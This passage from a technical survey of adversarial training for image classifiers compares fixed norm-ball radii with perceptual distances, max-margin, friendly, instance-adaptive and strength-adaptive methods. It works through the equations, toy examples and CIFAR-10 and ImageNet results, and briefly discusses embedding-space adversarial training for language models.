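No radius can separate perturbations that change the label from those that preserve it if some of the label-preserving ones are larger. Suppose that changing an image's label takes a perturbation of size 10, but some perturbations of size 15 preserve it. Training with a radius below 10 does not protect the model against those larger perturbations, while training with a radius of 15 also teaches it to ignore perturbations that change the label.

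A better distance would need to place each image closer to every image with the same label than to any image with a different label. Tramèr and colleagues proved that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task, because with that distance, giving each image the label of its nearest labelled example would classify every image correctly.

A fixed threshold may still be a useful approximation. In *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) asked online workers to compare photographs from ImageNet-100 with perturbed versions. Each worker saw one image for a second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then the other image for a second, and judged whether the two were the same. For L-infinity perturbations, workers called the images different in 7% of pairs at 2/255, 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255. They also called 4.1% of identical pairs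 different. Perturbations of 8/255 are often visible in these photographs, though people can notice changes much smaller than those that would make them give the image a new label.

Laidlaw and colleagues then tested LPIPS, the Euclidean distance between a neural network's normalized internal activations for two images. Across the types of attack in the study, the average LPIPS distance had a correlation of 0.94 with the share of image pairs that workers called different, well above the correlation for the L-2 norm.

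Perceptual adversarial training replaces the norm ball with the set of images within a given LPIPS distance. The table compares it with ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-50 for both. The last column gives the share of images that the model still classified correctly under all four attack types: L-infinity, L-2, small spatial distortions and colour changes.

| Training set of perturbations | Natural accuracy | L-infinity attack, 8/255 | All four attack types |
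|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity ball | 86.8% | 49.0% | 1.0% |
| LPIPS ball | 71.6% | 28.7% | 27.8% |

The broader protection is substantial, but so is the loss of accuracy on unperturbed images and against the standard attack. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, found that the usual version of LPIPS, based on a network called AlexNet, could not distinguish perturbations that change the label from those that do not. A version based on an adversarially trained network could, so getting a good perceptual distance for training a robust model may require already having a robust model.

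### One radius for every image

Tramèr and colleagues define ε*(x) as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the true label of image x. The human studies suggest that ε* varies widely. At radius 0.3, careful editing by hand changed the label of only about a quarter of the digits. If a single radius must preserve the true label of every image, it can be no larger than the smallest ε* in the dataset, so most images get less protection than they could have.

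Balaji and colleagues responded by giving each training image its own radius, adjusted according to whether an attack succeeded. Images that ended up with small radii were often ambiguous and visibly changed class at 16/255, while those with large radii still clearly belonged to their class. Natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by about four percentage points, and accuracy under PGD fell by about one. This supports their view that a common radius lowers natural accuracy. However, the radii reflect the model's errors rather than human judgements, so they do not measure ε*.

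Addepalli and colleagues keep a common limit but treat the perturbations inside it differently. They aim for robustness at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, where some perturbations change what people see and others do not. They train in the standard way up to 12/255, and beyond that they alternate between two kinds of step. In one, the attack raises the loss while keeping the LPIPS distance low, so that the original label probably still applies. In the other, the attack only raises the loss, and the model learns to match a blend of its own predictions for the original image and for a more strongly perturbed one. This lets the model's answer shift as the image begins to resemble another class.

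The method had almost the same natural accuracy as adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which was then the best method on RobustBench that used no extra data: 85.32% against AWP's 85.36%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was higher, at 58.04% against 56.17%, as was accuracy at 16/255, at 35.31% against 30.87%. The test at 16/255 used only gradient-free attacks, because gradient attacks of that size on a robust model tend to change the true label. This makes it an easier test than AutoAttack, so the figures at 8/255 and 16/255 are not comparable.

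### Choosing the radius in advance

The usual CIFAR-10 radius of 8/255 is a convention, and the evidence doesn't support a simple formula for a better one. Setting the radius to half the smallest distance between classes would give 27/255, but Tramèr and colleagues cite an earlier study in which perturbations of 25/255 reliably fooled human labellers on CIFAR-10. *Utilizing Class Separation Distance for the Evaluation of Corruption Robustness* (2022) tested a radius based on class separation, but for robustness to image corruptions rather than attacks. The best training radius was less than a fifth of the class-separation radius on CIFAR-10 and about twice that radius on a simple two-dimensional dataset.

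If the radius is too small, the model may have little protection just outside it. For example, an MNIST model trained at 0.3 has very little robustness at 0.4. If the radius is too large, natural accuracy falls. A ResNet-50 that Balaji and colleagues trained on ImageNet at 16/255 had a natural accuracy of 50.99%, compared with 75.80% after ordinary training.

Language models turn each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Because searching for harmful prompts token by token is slow, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, perturbed the embeddings directly, within an L-2 ball around each one. Nobody can look at a perturbed embedding and say whether its meaning has changed, so they had no human scale for the radius. They set it relative to the average size of the model's embeddings,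 at 0.05 to 0.1 depending on the model. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) uses the same kind of scale for GPT-2 and tries 0.05, 0.075 and 0.10. The radius could also be judged against the distance to the nearest other token. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), which concerns verification and not training, the median L-infinity distance of this kind in a small language model is 0.106, and the chosen radii are only 0.001 to 0.002. Theory does not yet settle the choice. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, proved for a simplified model that an upper bound on error under attack falls as the embedding radius grows, which gives no reason to stop at any particular value. In practice, the training can also make a model's ordinary answers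 worse. They used a radius of 0.05 for six models, and the share of ordinary answers that a judge preferred to those of a reference model fell from 91% to 77% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 91% to 16% for Mistral-7B.

### The case for a fixed norm ball

Despite these problems, a norm ball is easier to check than the alternatives. Anyone can tell whether a perturbation belongs to it from the original image, the perturbed image and ε, without human judges, a perceptual network or the model under attack. Addepalli and colleagues kept the L-p norm at larger radii for this reason, arguing that a truly perceptual measure would be as hard to build as a model that reproduces human answers.

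Because the ball does not depend on the model, it also allows fair comparisons. Two models tested at 8/255 have the same set of allowed perturbations, even if the attack picks different ones for each. But the set of perturbations that raise the loss to ρ differs from model to model. Perceptual distances can have the same drawback. In one version of perceptual adversarial training, the LPIPS distance is computed with the network being trained, so the allowed set changes with every update.

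Norm balls also make certificates possible, meaning proofs that no allowed perturbation changes the model's answer. One simple certificate assumes that each class score changes by at most L per unit of distance. Suppose the score of the correct class leads all others by g. A perturbation of size ε can lower the correct score by at most Lε and raise another by at most Lε, so the lead shrinks by at most 2Lε. No perturbation smaller than g/(2L) can therefore change the answer. If L is 10 and the lead is 1, for example, the certified radius is 0.05, or 12.75/255. As the MNIST example shows, such a proof cannot establish that the unchanged answer is still right.

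Norm balls are useful in testing because they allow comparisons and certificates, including for a model trained under a loss constraint. In training, the advantage of a fixed ball is that progress is easy to see, since a falling adversarial loss on the training images means that the model has become more robust to the attack. Under a loss constraint, the adversarial loss stays near ρ, so progress has to be measured by the size of the perturbations.

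## How does training on perturbations that only just cause an error work?

A loss constraint needs a threshold, and the most natural choice is the loss at which the classifier's answer changes from right to wrong. Inputs with exactly that loss form the decision boundary of the correct class. Three methods from 2018 to 2020 train on perturbations at or near this boundary. Max-margin adversarial training searches for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Friendly adversarial training runs an ordinary attack but stops it soon after the first error. Instance adaptive adversarial training, by Balaji and colleagues, gives each image its own radius.

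With more than two classes, cross-entropy can vary at the decision boundary. With ten classes, it ranges from ln 2 to ln 10 (about 0.69 to 2.30), depending on how the probability is divided among the wrong classes.

Ding and colleagues avoid this problem by defining the boundary with the logit margin loss:

LM(x, y) = max { zⱼ : j ≠ y } − z_y

The loss is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class. If the correct class has a logit of 3 and the others have 1 and −2, the loss is −2. The loss is negative when the classifier is right, positive when it is wrong and zero on the boundary, so an input's margin is the size of the smallest perturbation that raises the loss to zero. Multiplying all the logits by ten would change the loss from −2 to −20, but the points where it is zero would stay the same. With any other threshold, the points where the loss reaches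 it would depend on the scale of the logits.

### Enlarging the margin

Max-margin adversarial training tries to increase the margin of every image that the model classifies correctly, up to a limit d_max. Writing d(x) for the margin, the objective is

min over θ of Σ max { 0, d_max − d(xᵢ) } + β Σ ℓ(f(xⱼ; θ), yⱼ)

The first sum covers the correctly classified images and the second covers the misclassified ones, for which ℓ is an ordinary classification loss. The constant β sets the balance between the two sums. Once an image's margin exceeds d_max, its term in the first sum is zero.

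Minimizing this objective requires computing how the margin changes with θ. This is harder than in standard adversarial training because θ determines which perturbations cause an error, whereas the norm ball is the same for every θ. Danskin's theorem does not apply when the allowed set depends on θ.

Ding and colleagues proved that a simple procedure still works. It finds the smallest perturbation δ* that causes an error, holds it fixed, and updates θ to lower the loss at x + δ*. Before the update, x + δ* is on the decision boundary. Afterwards, its loss is negative, so the model classifies it correctly and the boundary is further from x in that direction.

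The proof assumes that δ* is unique. If two perturbations in different directions were equally small, lowering the loss at one could leave the boundary just as close in the other direction. When the loss and norm are also smooth, the gradient of the margin with respect to θ is a multiple of the gradient of the loss at x + δ*. To first order, lowering the loss there by a small amount Δ increases the margin by Δ divided by the dual norm of the loss's gradient with respect to the input.

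In practice, Ding and colleagues found the gradients of the logit margin loss unstable, because the highest wrong class can change abruptly. They replaced the maximum with a smooth function:

SLM(x, y) = log Σ { exp(zⱼ) : j ≠ y } − z_y

This soft logit margin loss (SLM) is never lower than LM, and with ten classes it is at most ln 9 (about 2.2) higher. It therefore reaches zero at or before the true boundary, and the resulting radius is never larger than the margin. Cross-entropy equals log(1 + exp(SLM)), so SLM is zero exactly when the cross-entropy is ln 2 and the correct class has a probability of one half. The practical method is therefore a loss constraint with ρ = ln 2, even though its original purpose was to enlarge margins.

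### Searching for the smallest perturbation

The search starts from a radius stored for each image, which is the size of the perturbation that the previous search found. It has two stages:

1. Run PGD at the stored radius. In the CIFAR-10 experiments this took ten steps.
2. Keep the direction of the resulting perturbation and change only its length. If the model still classifies the perturbed image correctly, look for the zero of the loss at greater lengths, up to 1.05 times d_max. If the model is wrong, look at shorter lengths. Ten rounds of binary search locate the zero.

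Suppose the stored radius is 8/255 for both images in the example of the toy classifier with three grey pixels. PGD causes an error on the plain grey image, whose logit is 2, so the search shortens the perturbation to 5.1/255. The image with a logit of 5 is still correctly classified at 8/255, so the search lengthens the perturbation to 12.75/255.

Both answers are exact in this linear model, but with a neural network the search can overestimate the radius because it never changes direction in the second stage.

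Training then updates θ with cross-entropy, whose gradient points in the same direction as SLM's. Misclassified images enter the loss unperturbed. For correctly classified images, the loss on the original has a weight of one third, and the loss on the perturbed version has a weight of two thirds, provided that the perturbation is smaller than d_max. Ding and colleagues added the loss on the originals because, without it, the model's loss became so flat around each image that PGD had trouble finding errors. The weights of one third and two thirds worked best of the three pairs they tried.

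### Progress without a falling loss

As under any loss constraint, the adversarial loss stays near its threshold, here about 0.69, and progress shows in the size of the perturbations.

The toy model shows how the perturbations grow. The plain grey image has a margin of 5.1/255. Suppose an update adds 0.5 to its logit everywhere. The loss at the old perturbation falls from 0.69 to 0.47, and the margin grows to 6.4/255. The next search finds a perturbation of size 6.4/255, where the loss is again 0.69. Each update lowers the loss at the current perturbation, and the next search replaces that perturbation with a larger one.

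Ding and colleagues accordingly selected their final models by the average radius that the search found on 5,000 images held back from training.

### What a fixed radius does to the margin

The same theory describes standard adversarial training. Suppose an update lowers the highest logit margin loss in the norm ball of radius ε below its previous value, ρ*. Ding and colleagues proved that R(ρ*), the smallest radius at which a perturbation reaches a loss of ρ*, cannot shrink. If it did, some perturbation inside the ball would still reach ρ* after the update, so the highest loss would not have fallen.

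What this means for the margin depends on ε:

- If ε equals the margin, ρ* is zero and R(ρ*) is the margin itself, so the margin cannot shrink.
- If ε is smaller than the margin, ρ* is at most zero and R(ρ*) is a lower bound on the margin. Training raises that lower bound.
- If ε is larger than the margin, ρ* is at least zero and R(ρ*) is an upper bound on the margin. Training raises the upper bound, which does not guarantee any increase in the margin.

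For example, if an image has a margin of 10/255 in training at 8/255, an update that lowers the highest loss in the ball might reduce the margin to 9/255. It cannot reduce it to 8/255 or less, because every perturbation in the ball still has a negative loss. An image with a margin of 3/255 has no such protection, so the highest loss in the ball might fall from 4 to 3 while the margin shrinks from 3/255 to 2/255.

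These results assume that the attack finds the true maximum. For cross-entropy they hold only approximately, and only when ε is no larger than the radius at which SLM reaches zero.

To see whether this happens in practice, Ding and colleagues measured the L-2 margins of 500 CIFAR-10 training images after every epoch, using a smallest-perturbation attack with 1,000 steps. They compared standard training at a radius of 2.5 with max-margin training at a d_max of 3.0. Average margins grew under both methods, but by the end, 37.8% of the images had margins below 0.05 under standard training, compared with 20.4% under max-margin training. Standard training also pushed some margins above 2.5. A misclassified image has a margin of zero by definition, so some of the margins below 0.05 probably belong to images the model gets wrong without an attack.

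*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) provides more direct evidence by measuring how the decision boundary moves during an update. Among images with margins below 8/255, standard adversarial training moved the boundary closer to some, while DyART, the method the paper introduces, moved it closer to a smaller share.

The theory also suggests that training at a large fixed radius should start with a smaller one. Margins are close to zero at the beginning of training, so a large ε exceeds nearly all of them. When Ding and colleagues trained at 24/255 from the start, natural accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 10.90%, close to chance. Increasing the radius from zero to 24/255 over 50 epochs raised it to 58.36%. But standard training at 8/255 works without a gradual start, even though 8/255 also exceeds most margins at first. Training often still makes progress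 when the radius exceeds the margin, although the theory no longer guarantees it.

### Accuracy across radii

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for L-infinity attacks. An image counted as robust only if the model withstood ten PGD attacks with random starting points and 310 more attacks transferred from other models. The last column averages natural accuracy and robust accuracy at eight radii from 4/255 to 32/255.

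| Training method | Natural accuracy | 8/255 | 16/255 | 24/255 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 8/255 | 85.14% | 46.47% | 12.33% | 1.56% | 27.27% |
| Standard, ε = 16/255 | 68.86% | 46.09% | 22.73% | 7.01% | 28.28% |
| Standard, ε = 24/255 | 10.90% | 10.34% | 10.00% | 9.69% | 9.95% |
| Max-margin, d_max = 12/255 | 88.59% | 43.42% | 11.45% | 1.43% | 26.87% |
| Max-margin, d_max = 20/255 | 86.56% | 46.89% | 16.55% | 3.25% | 28.86% |
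| Max-margin, d_max = 32/255 | 84.36% | 47.18% | 18.91% | 4.77% | 29.39% |
| TRADES | 84.92% | 52.92% | 18.23% | 3.57% | 30.46% |

The clearest advantage of max-margin training is that its threshold is easier to choose. Raising d_max from 12/255 to 32/255 reduced natural accuracy by about four percentage points, while raising ε from 8/255 to 16/255 reduced it by more than sixteen. A d_max of 32/255 does little harm because training uses smaller perturbations on images that are much closer to the decision boundary.

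The gain in robustness is less impressive. With d_max at 32/255, robust accuracy at 8/255 was less than one percentage point higher than with standard training. At 16/255 it was about six and a half points higher, but still lower than for the model trained at 16/255. TRADES, which adds a penalty when the model's answers differ between an original and a perturbed image, had the highest average. That comparison is not entirely fair, because Ding and colleagues downloaded the TRADES model, which is a larger network than theirs.

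Evaluations with PGD may also have overestimated the robustness of max-margin training, since *Improving Adversarial Training using Vulnerability-Aware Perturbation Budget* (Fakorede, Atsague and Tian, 2024) reports a much lower AutoAttack score for it than for standard training. *Does simple trump complex?* (2025) still lists max-margin training among the prominent methods of margin maximization.

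### Stopping an attack after the first error

Friendly adversarial training needs much less change to the usual procedure. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, kept the norm ball but chose a different perturbation inside it:

δ = argmin { ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) : ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε and ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) − minₖ ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), k) ≥ m }

The second condition requires the loss for the correct label to exceed the loss for the model's preferred label by at least a positive margin m. With cross-entropy, this difference equals the gap between the two labels' logits, so the condition is the same as LM ≥ m, meaning that the preferred label's logit must exceed the correct label's by at least m.

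Among the perturbations that meet both conditions, the method chooses the one with the lowest loss, whereas standard training would choose the one with the highest. A friendly perturbation can be any size within ε, but a loss constraint would minimize its size. If no perturbation in the ball causes a sufficiently confident error, the problem as written has no solution, so the practical algorithm uses the highest-loss perturbation it can find, as in standard training.

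That algorithm is PGD with an early stop. Before each step, it checks whether the model misclassifies the current perturbed image. After the first error, the attack takes τ more steps, or fewer if it reaches the usual maximum number of steps first. With τ = 0 it stops at the first error, and with τ equal to the maximum it becomes ordinary PGD.

In the toy classifier, each PGD step of 2/255 lowers the logit of class 1 by about 0.78. The plain grey image starts with a logit of 2, which falls to 1.22, 0.43 and then −0.35. With τ = 0 the attack stops there, at a perturbation size of 6/255, whereas standard PGD would continue to 8/255. The second image starts with a logit of 5 and still has a logit of 1.86 at 8/255, so it receives the full perturbation under both methods.

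Zhang and colleagues treat τ times the step size as an approximation of m, although the product is a distance in pixel values and m is a difference in loss. An extra step increases LM more where the loss is steep than where it is flat, so a fixed τ does not enforce the same m on every image.

The attack stops early because a perturbation far beyond the boundary may move an image in among those of another class, which makes the two classes hard to separate. This resembles the argument about overlapping balls, but Zhang and colleagues looked for the mixing inside the network. They trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and plotted the outputs of its seventh layer. The classes were separate for the original images and heavily mixed after 20 steps of PGD, but not significantly mixed when the attack stopped at the first error.

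Stopping early also saves computation. The average number of steps per image rose during training because errors became harder to find. Like the growing radius in max-margin training, this rise is a sign of progress that may not be visible in the adversarial loss.

### What the friendly method gains

In experiments with a ResNet-18 and a smaller network, increasing τ steadily reduced natural accuracy. Robust accuracy rose at first but levelled off once τ reached about 2. Most of the benefit of adversarial training therefore came from perturbations not far past the boundary.

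Stopping the attack early also made larger training radii usable. On CIFAR-10, standard training failed above about ε = 0.06, or 15/255, while the friendly method still worked. With τ = 3, the friendly method's performance began to fall above 0.09, or 23/255, presumably because the attack again went too far past the boundary.

The next table gives results for a larger network, a WideResNet-32-10, tested with PGD-20 at 8/255.

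| Training method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, ε = 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% |
| Friendly, ε = 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% |
| Friendly, ε = 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% |

At the same radius as standard training, the friendly method improved natural accuracy by two points with little change in robustness. Doubling the radius removed that gain but added about four points of robust accuracy. However, the figures for standard training come from the original model by Mądry and colleagues, so differences in training set-up may explain part of the gap.

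Zhang and colleagues' results support the claim that standard adversarial training sacrifices more natural accuracy than necessary. This is weaker than their conclusion that robustness need not compromise natural accuracy. Balaji and colleagues reached 95.50% natural accuracy with ordinary training of the same type of network, about six points higher than the best friendly model in the table. Researchers still compare new methods with friendly adversarial training, and *Generalist++* (2025) includes it among the baselines for improving natural accuracy.

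Zhang and colleagues also justify the method with an upper bound on adversarial risk, the probability that some perturbation in the ball makes the classifier err:

adversarial risk ≤ E[ ℓ(f(x), y) ] + E[ ℓ* ]

Here E is the average over the data distribution. If some perturbation in the ball causes an error, ℓ* is m plus the lowest loss among the perturbations that do. Otherwise, ℓ* is the highest loss in the ball. The bound requires a loss of at least 1 on every error, and cross-entropy divided by ln 2 meets this requirement. Each input on which an attack can cause an error then adds at least 1 to the right-hand side, and no input adds less than 0. Training can therefore ignore the highest losses beyond the boundary and still minimize an upper bound on adversarial risk.

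The bound does not show that the resulting model will be more robust than one from standard training, because minimizing a tighter upper bound can still lead to more actual errors. The bound also applies to the whole data distribution and an exact search, while training uses a finite set of images and PGD. If PGD misses an error, the image may contribute less than 1 to the loss, so the measured training loss is no longer guaranteed to be an upper bound on the errors.

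### Adjusting the radius between epochs

Balaji and colleagues store a radius εᵢ for each image i and update it once per epoch. The candidate for the new radius depends on up to two PGD attacks:

- If the attack at εᵢ + γ fails, the candidate is εᵢ + γ.
- If that attack succeeds but the attack at εᵢ fails, the candidate is εᵢ.
- If both attacks succeed, the candidate is εᵢ − γ.

The new radius is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the candidate. On CIFAR-10, γ was 1.9/255, so a radius could change by at most 0.19/255 per epoch. Moving from 8/255 to 11/255 takes at least 16 epochs.

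If the model stopped changing and the attacks were exact, the radius would settle at or just inside the boundary, at most γ below the margin. The perturbation used in training is usually just too small to cause an error, which differs slightly from the other methods, where the search is for a perturbation that does cause one.

An untrained model gets most images wrong, so the radii would shrink quickly at the start. To prevent this, training begins with a warm-up at a fixed radius of 8/255, which lasted five epochs for the ResNet-18. Without the warm-up, natural accuracy was higher, at 89.62%, but accuracy under a 1,000-step PGD attack was only 38.08%.

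With the warm-up, natural accuracy rose from 83.20% under standard adversarial training to 87.26%, and accuracy under the same attack fell from 42.36% to 41.16%. On CIFAR-100, natural accuracy rose from 55.11% to 63.90%, and accuracy under attack fell from 19.91% to 17.11%.

A smaller fixed radius would also have raised natural accuracy while reducing robustness. To check that their method did better than this, Balaji and colleagues trained models at each fixed radius from 1/255 to 8/255. The adaptive model had higher natural accuracy than fixed-radius models of similar robustness. Its average radius settled at about 11/255, so the improvement came from using smaller perturbations on some images and larger ones on others, not from using smaller perturbations overall.

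The trade-off is larger on ImageNet. The table compares two ResNet-50 models under a 1,000-step PGD attack aimed at a randomly chosen wrong label. This attack is easier to resist than one that can succeed with any wrong label.

| Test radius | Fixed training radius of 16/255 | Adaptive radii |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (natural accuracy) | 50.99% | 62.71% |
| 4/255 | 50.89% | 61.52% |
| 8/255 | 49.11% | 54.63% |
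| 12/255 | 44.71% | 39.90% |
| 16/255 | 35.82% | 22.72% |

The adaptive model was better up to 8/255 and much worse at 16/255. The only fixed radius in this comparison is 16/255, so the table cannot show whether a smaller fixed radius, such as 8/255, would have given about the same result.

### Limits on size and images already misclassified

The three methods treat the fixed radius differently, but all of them can leave an image unperturbed if the model already gets it wrong.

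| Method | Role of the fixed radius | Upper limit on the perturbation | Images already misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | Same for every image | ε | Perturbed to raise the loss further |
| Max-margin | None | d_max, above which the adversarial term disappears | Unperturbed |
| Friendly | Serves only as a limit | ε | Unperturbed if τ = 0, otherwise τ more steps |
| Instance adaptive | Used only in the warm-up | None | Unperturbed |

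The three methods differ most on images far from the decision boundary. If an image has a margin of 20/255, max-margin training with a d_max of 32/255 uses a perturbation of about 20/255, and instance adaptive training eventually uses nearly as much, while friendly training with a limit of 8/255 stops at that limit. For an image with a margin of 3/255, all three use a perturbation close to 3/255, apart from any overshoot by the friendly attack's last step.

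The methods also differ in how much computation they need. Friendly training takes fewer attack steps than standard training, whereas max-margin training adds a binary search and instance adaptive training adds one or two attacks per image. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Adaptive Perturbation Radii for Adversarial Training*, describe a conflict between finding exact radii and limiting computation, and propose adjusting radii without a search. Fakorede and colleagues instead use a formula that multiplies 8/255 by exp(αg), where g is the probability of the correct class minus the highest probability of any other class. With α at 0.58, as in one of their CIFAR-10 experiments, the radius ranges from about 4.5/255 for a confident error to 14.3/255 for a confident correct answer.

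This formula gives misclassified images a smaller perturbation than usual, but not zero. It also does not account for the boundary, so the attack can push an image well past it. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.95% to 49.96%, while natural accuracy fell from 84.10% to 83.78%. The training schedule may have contributed, since the first 80 of the 110 epochs used a radius of only 4/255.

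More recent experiments support weaker perturbations for images that the model gets wrong. In *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied training with a one-step attack, which is fast but can make robustness collapse suddenly. They divided each batch of 128 images into 32 groups by the model's confidence and changed the perturbation radius for one group at a time. Reducing the radius from 8/255 to 4/255 for the lowest-confidence group, mostly misclassified images, raised natural accuracy by 1.06 points and accuracy under PGD by 0.47 points. In a separate test with four larger groups, raising the radius to 16/255 for the lowest-confidence group made a collapse more likely, but raising it for the highest-confidence group did not.

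In *Robust Alignment*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) selected correctly classified images near the boundary, which a perturbation of only 0.8/255 could cause the model to misclassify. They reduced the training perturbations on these images to 0.8/255 or to zero. This hardly changed the model's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved natural accuracy. Reducing the perturbations on the other correctly classified images made the model much less robust.

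This complicates the case for training at the boundary. The three methods weaken the attack on every image with a margin below 8/255, including many that Wang and colleagues would have perturbed in full. If an image has a margin of 5/255, a perturbation that stops at the boundary does not directly train the model against perturbations between 5/255 and 8/255. That may explain why these methods often improve natural accuracy more than robustness at 8/255. The evidence is indirect because Wang and colleagues reduced the perturbations on the other images to 0.8/255 or less, and stopping at the boundary would usually reduce them much less.

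## How does training to a chosen loss value work, and what does that value assume?

Max-margin and friendly adversarial training both end their search close to the decision boundary. Strength-adaptive adversarial training, which Yu and colleagues introduced in a 2022 preprint, ends the search at an adjustable loss value, ρ. They usually set ρ to 1.5. Max-margin training in effect stops at a loss of ln 2, about 0.69, so their attack normally continues well past that point.

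They objected to a fixed radius because the same radius can suit one network and be too large for another, and because a fixed-radius attack becomes weaker relative to the model as the model becomes more robust. Yu's 2024 doctoral thesis, *Exploring Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, presents training to a chosen loss value as one of several responses to robust overfitting.

In April 2026, Yu and colleagues published a journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*. The abstract gives the same two reasons and describes the same constraint, but its claims differ slightly. In 2022 they wrote that the method could "effectively avoid" robust overfitting, and in 2026 that it "effectively mitigates" it. They also replaced the claim that it could "flexibly control" the gap between natural and robust accuracy with a claim of "precise control". The parameter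 sweeps below date from the preprint.

### Widening the search until the loss reaches ρ

The attack handles each training image separately:

1. Compute the loss on the original image. If it is already ρ or more, use the image unchanged.
2. Otherwise, set the radius to 2/255 and take up to three PGD steps of size 2/255, checking the loss after each one.
3. If the loss is still below ρ, widen the radius by 2/255 and take up to three more steps, starting from the current perturbation.
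4. Repeat until the loss reaches ρ or the radius reaches ε_max.

In the printed pseudocode, reaching ρ ends only the inner loop of three steps, but an implementation has to end the whole search there, as the text describes. Training then updates θ to lower the cross-entropy on the resulting images, as in standard adversarial training.

In the toy classifier with three grey pixels, the plain grey image has a logit of 2, and the smallest perturbation that raises its loss to 1.5 has size 8.3/255. The search widens the radius in steps of 2/255, so it passes 8/255, where the loss is 1.42, and stops at 10/255, where the loss is 2.06. The second image, with a logit of 5, needs 15.9/255, and the search stops at 16/255 with a loss of 1.52. Although ρ is the same for both images, the first enters training with a noticeably higher loss only because its exact radius falls further below the next multiple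 of 2/255. Smaller increments would reduce the overshoot but take more steps.

The search already takes 13 PGD steps for the grey image and 22 for the second one, more than the seven that Mądry and colleagues used. A cap of 128/255 allows up to 192 steps. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that starting from radius zero is slow, and they call the best way to estimate the radius an open question.

With a neural network, the search can also overestimate the radius by more than one increment, because each widening continues from the previous perturbation and three steps can move a pixel value by only 6/255. If a pixel has reached −20/255 and its best direction reverses, three steps bring it back only to −14/255. At large radii, the attack therefore mostly extends a direction set early on.

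Starting at zero has the advantage of introducing the attack gradually. An untrained classifier with ten classes gives each a probability of about 0.1, so its loss is about 2.3. If ρ is 1.5, most images already exceed that loss and need no perturbation until the model starts learning to recognize them. Ding and colleagues had to raise the radius gradually by hand to train at 24/255, and Balaji and colleagues needed a warm-up period.

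Independent evidence supports starting with weaker attacks. In *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020) tracked the first 2,000 updates of CIFAR-10 models and found that a larger radius gave smaller gradients and kept the model near its starting point for longer. When they increased the radius linearly instead of fixing it, the natural error of a VGG network (an older design than ResNet) trained for 8/255 was 23.56% rather than 28.25%, while the error under PGD hardly changed.

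### The written objective has no size term

The 2022 preprint defines the perturbation as

δ = argmin { ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) : ℓ(f(x + δ; θ), y) ≥ ρ }

This formulation minimizes the loss and does not include the size of δ, which the loss constraint defined at the start minimizes. Friendly adversarial training similarly minimizes the loss, but only inside a norm ball.

Without a norm ball, any input with a loss of exactly ρ is a solution, however far it is from the original. For the plain grey image (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and a ρ of 1.5, one solution is 8.3/255 away. An equally good solution is (0, 0, 0.8375), which has two black pixels and a bright one and is 127.5/255 away.

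If an image's loss is already above ρ, the objective also has the odd effect of favoring a change that makes the image easier to classify. For example, if the correct label of the grey image were class 2, its loss would be 2.13, and minimizing the loss subject to a floor of 1.5 would take a perturbation of only 1.9/255. Such easier inputs also exist close to real images. Li and colleagues (2023), in *Squeeze Training for Adversarial Robustness*, call them collaborative examples, describe them as almost indistinguishable from the originals but with a far lower loss, and use them to improve adversarial training. In strength-adaptive training they would be an unintended result of the objective, and the algorithm never produces them deliberately, because it leaves an image alone if its loss is already high enough.

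Yu and colleagues present ordinary training (ρ ≤ 0) and standard adversarial training (ρ → ∞) as the two extremes of their objective. This is true of their algorithm but not of their formula. Cross-entropy is never negative, so when ρ = 0 every image passes the algorithm's first check and enters training unchanged. With the same ρ, the formula would select the input with the lowest loss anywhere, which is the one the model most confidently assigns to that image's class. When ρ is infinite, the formula has no solution, but the algorithm runs until it reaches ε_max, which makes it a norm-constrained attack at that radius.

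All the experiments used the algorithm, so the mismatch doesn't affect their results. But the formula is a poor guide for anyone who wants to replace the search with a better one, because a stronger solver for the written objective could return images unrelated to the original. The algorithm's perturbations stay small only because it starts at the original image and widens the ball slowly, so it approximately minimizes ‖δ‖ subject to a loss of at least ρ.

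### The threshold as a probability

Cross-entropy is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct class, so a loss of ρ means that p = exp(−ρ). For ρ = 1.5, p is about 0.22. Whether the model's answer is correct depends on how it divides the remaining 0.78 among the other classes.

If the cross-entropy loss is below ln 2, the probability p that the model gives the correct class is above one half, so no other class can exceed it. *On Model Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Huang and Xu, 2019) proves this, along with a similar result for squared error below 0.25. The paper then treats an input with a loss above such a threshold as misclassified, which does not follow when there are more than two classes. In a ten-class problem, a cross-entropy loss above ln 10 does guarantee an error, because p is then below one tenth.

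Between the two values, the answer is right only if no wrong class has a probability above p. The remaining probability must therefore be spread over at least exp(ρ) − 1 wrong classes, rounded up.

| ρ | Probability of the correct class | Wrong classes that must share the rest for a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | Any number |
| 1.0 | 0.37 | At least 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.22 | At least 4 |
| 2.0 | 0.14 | At least 7 |
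| 2.2 | 0.11 | All 9 |
| 2.5 | 0.08 | Correct answer impossible |

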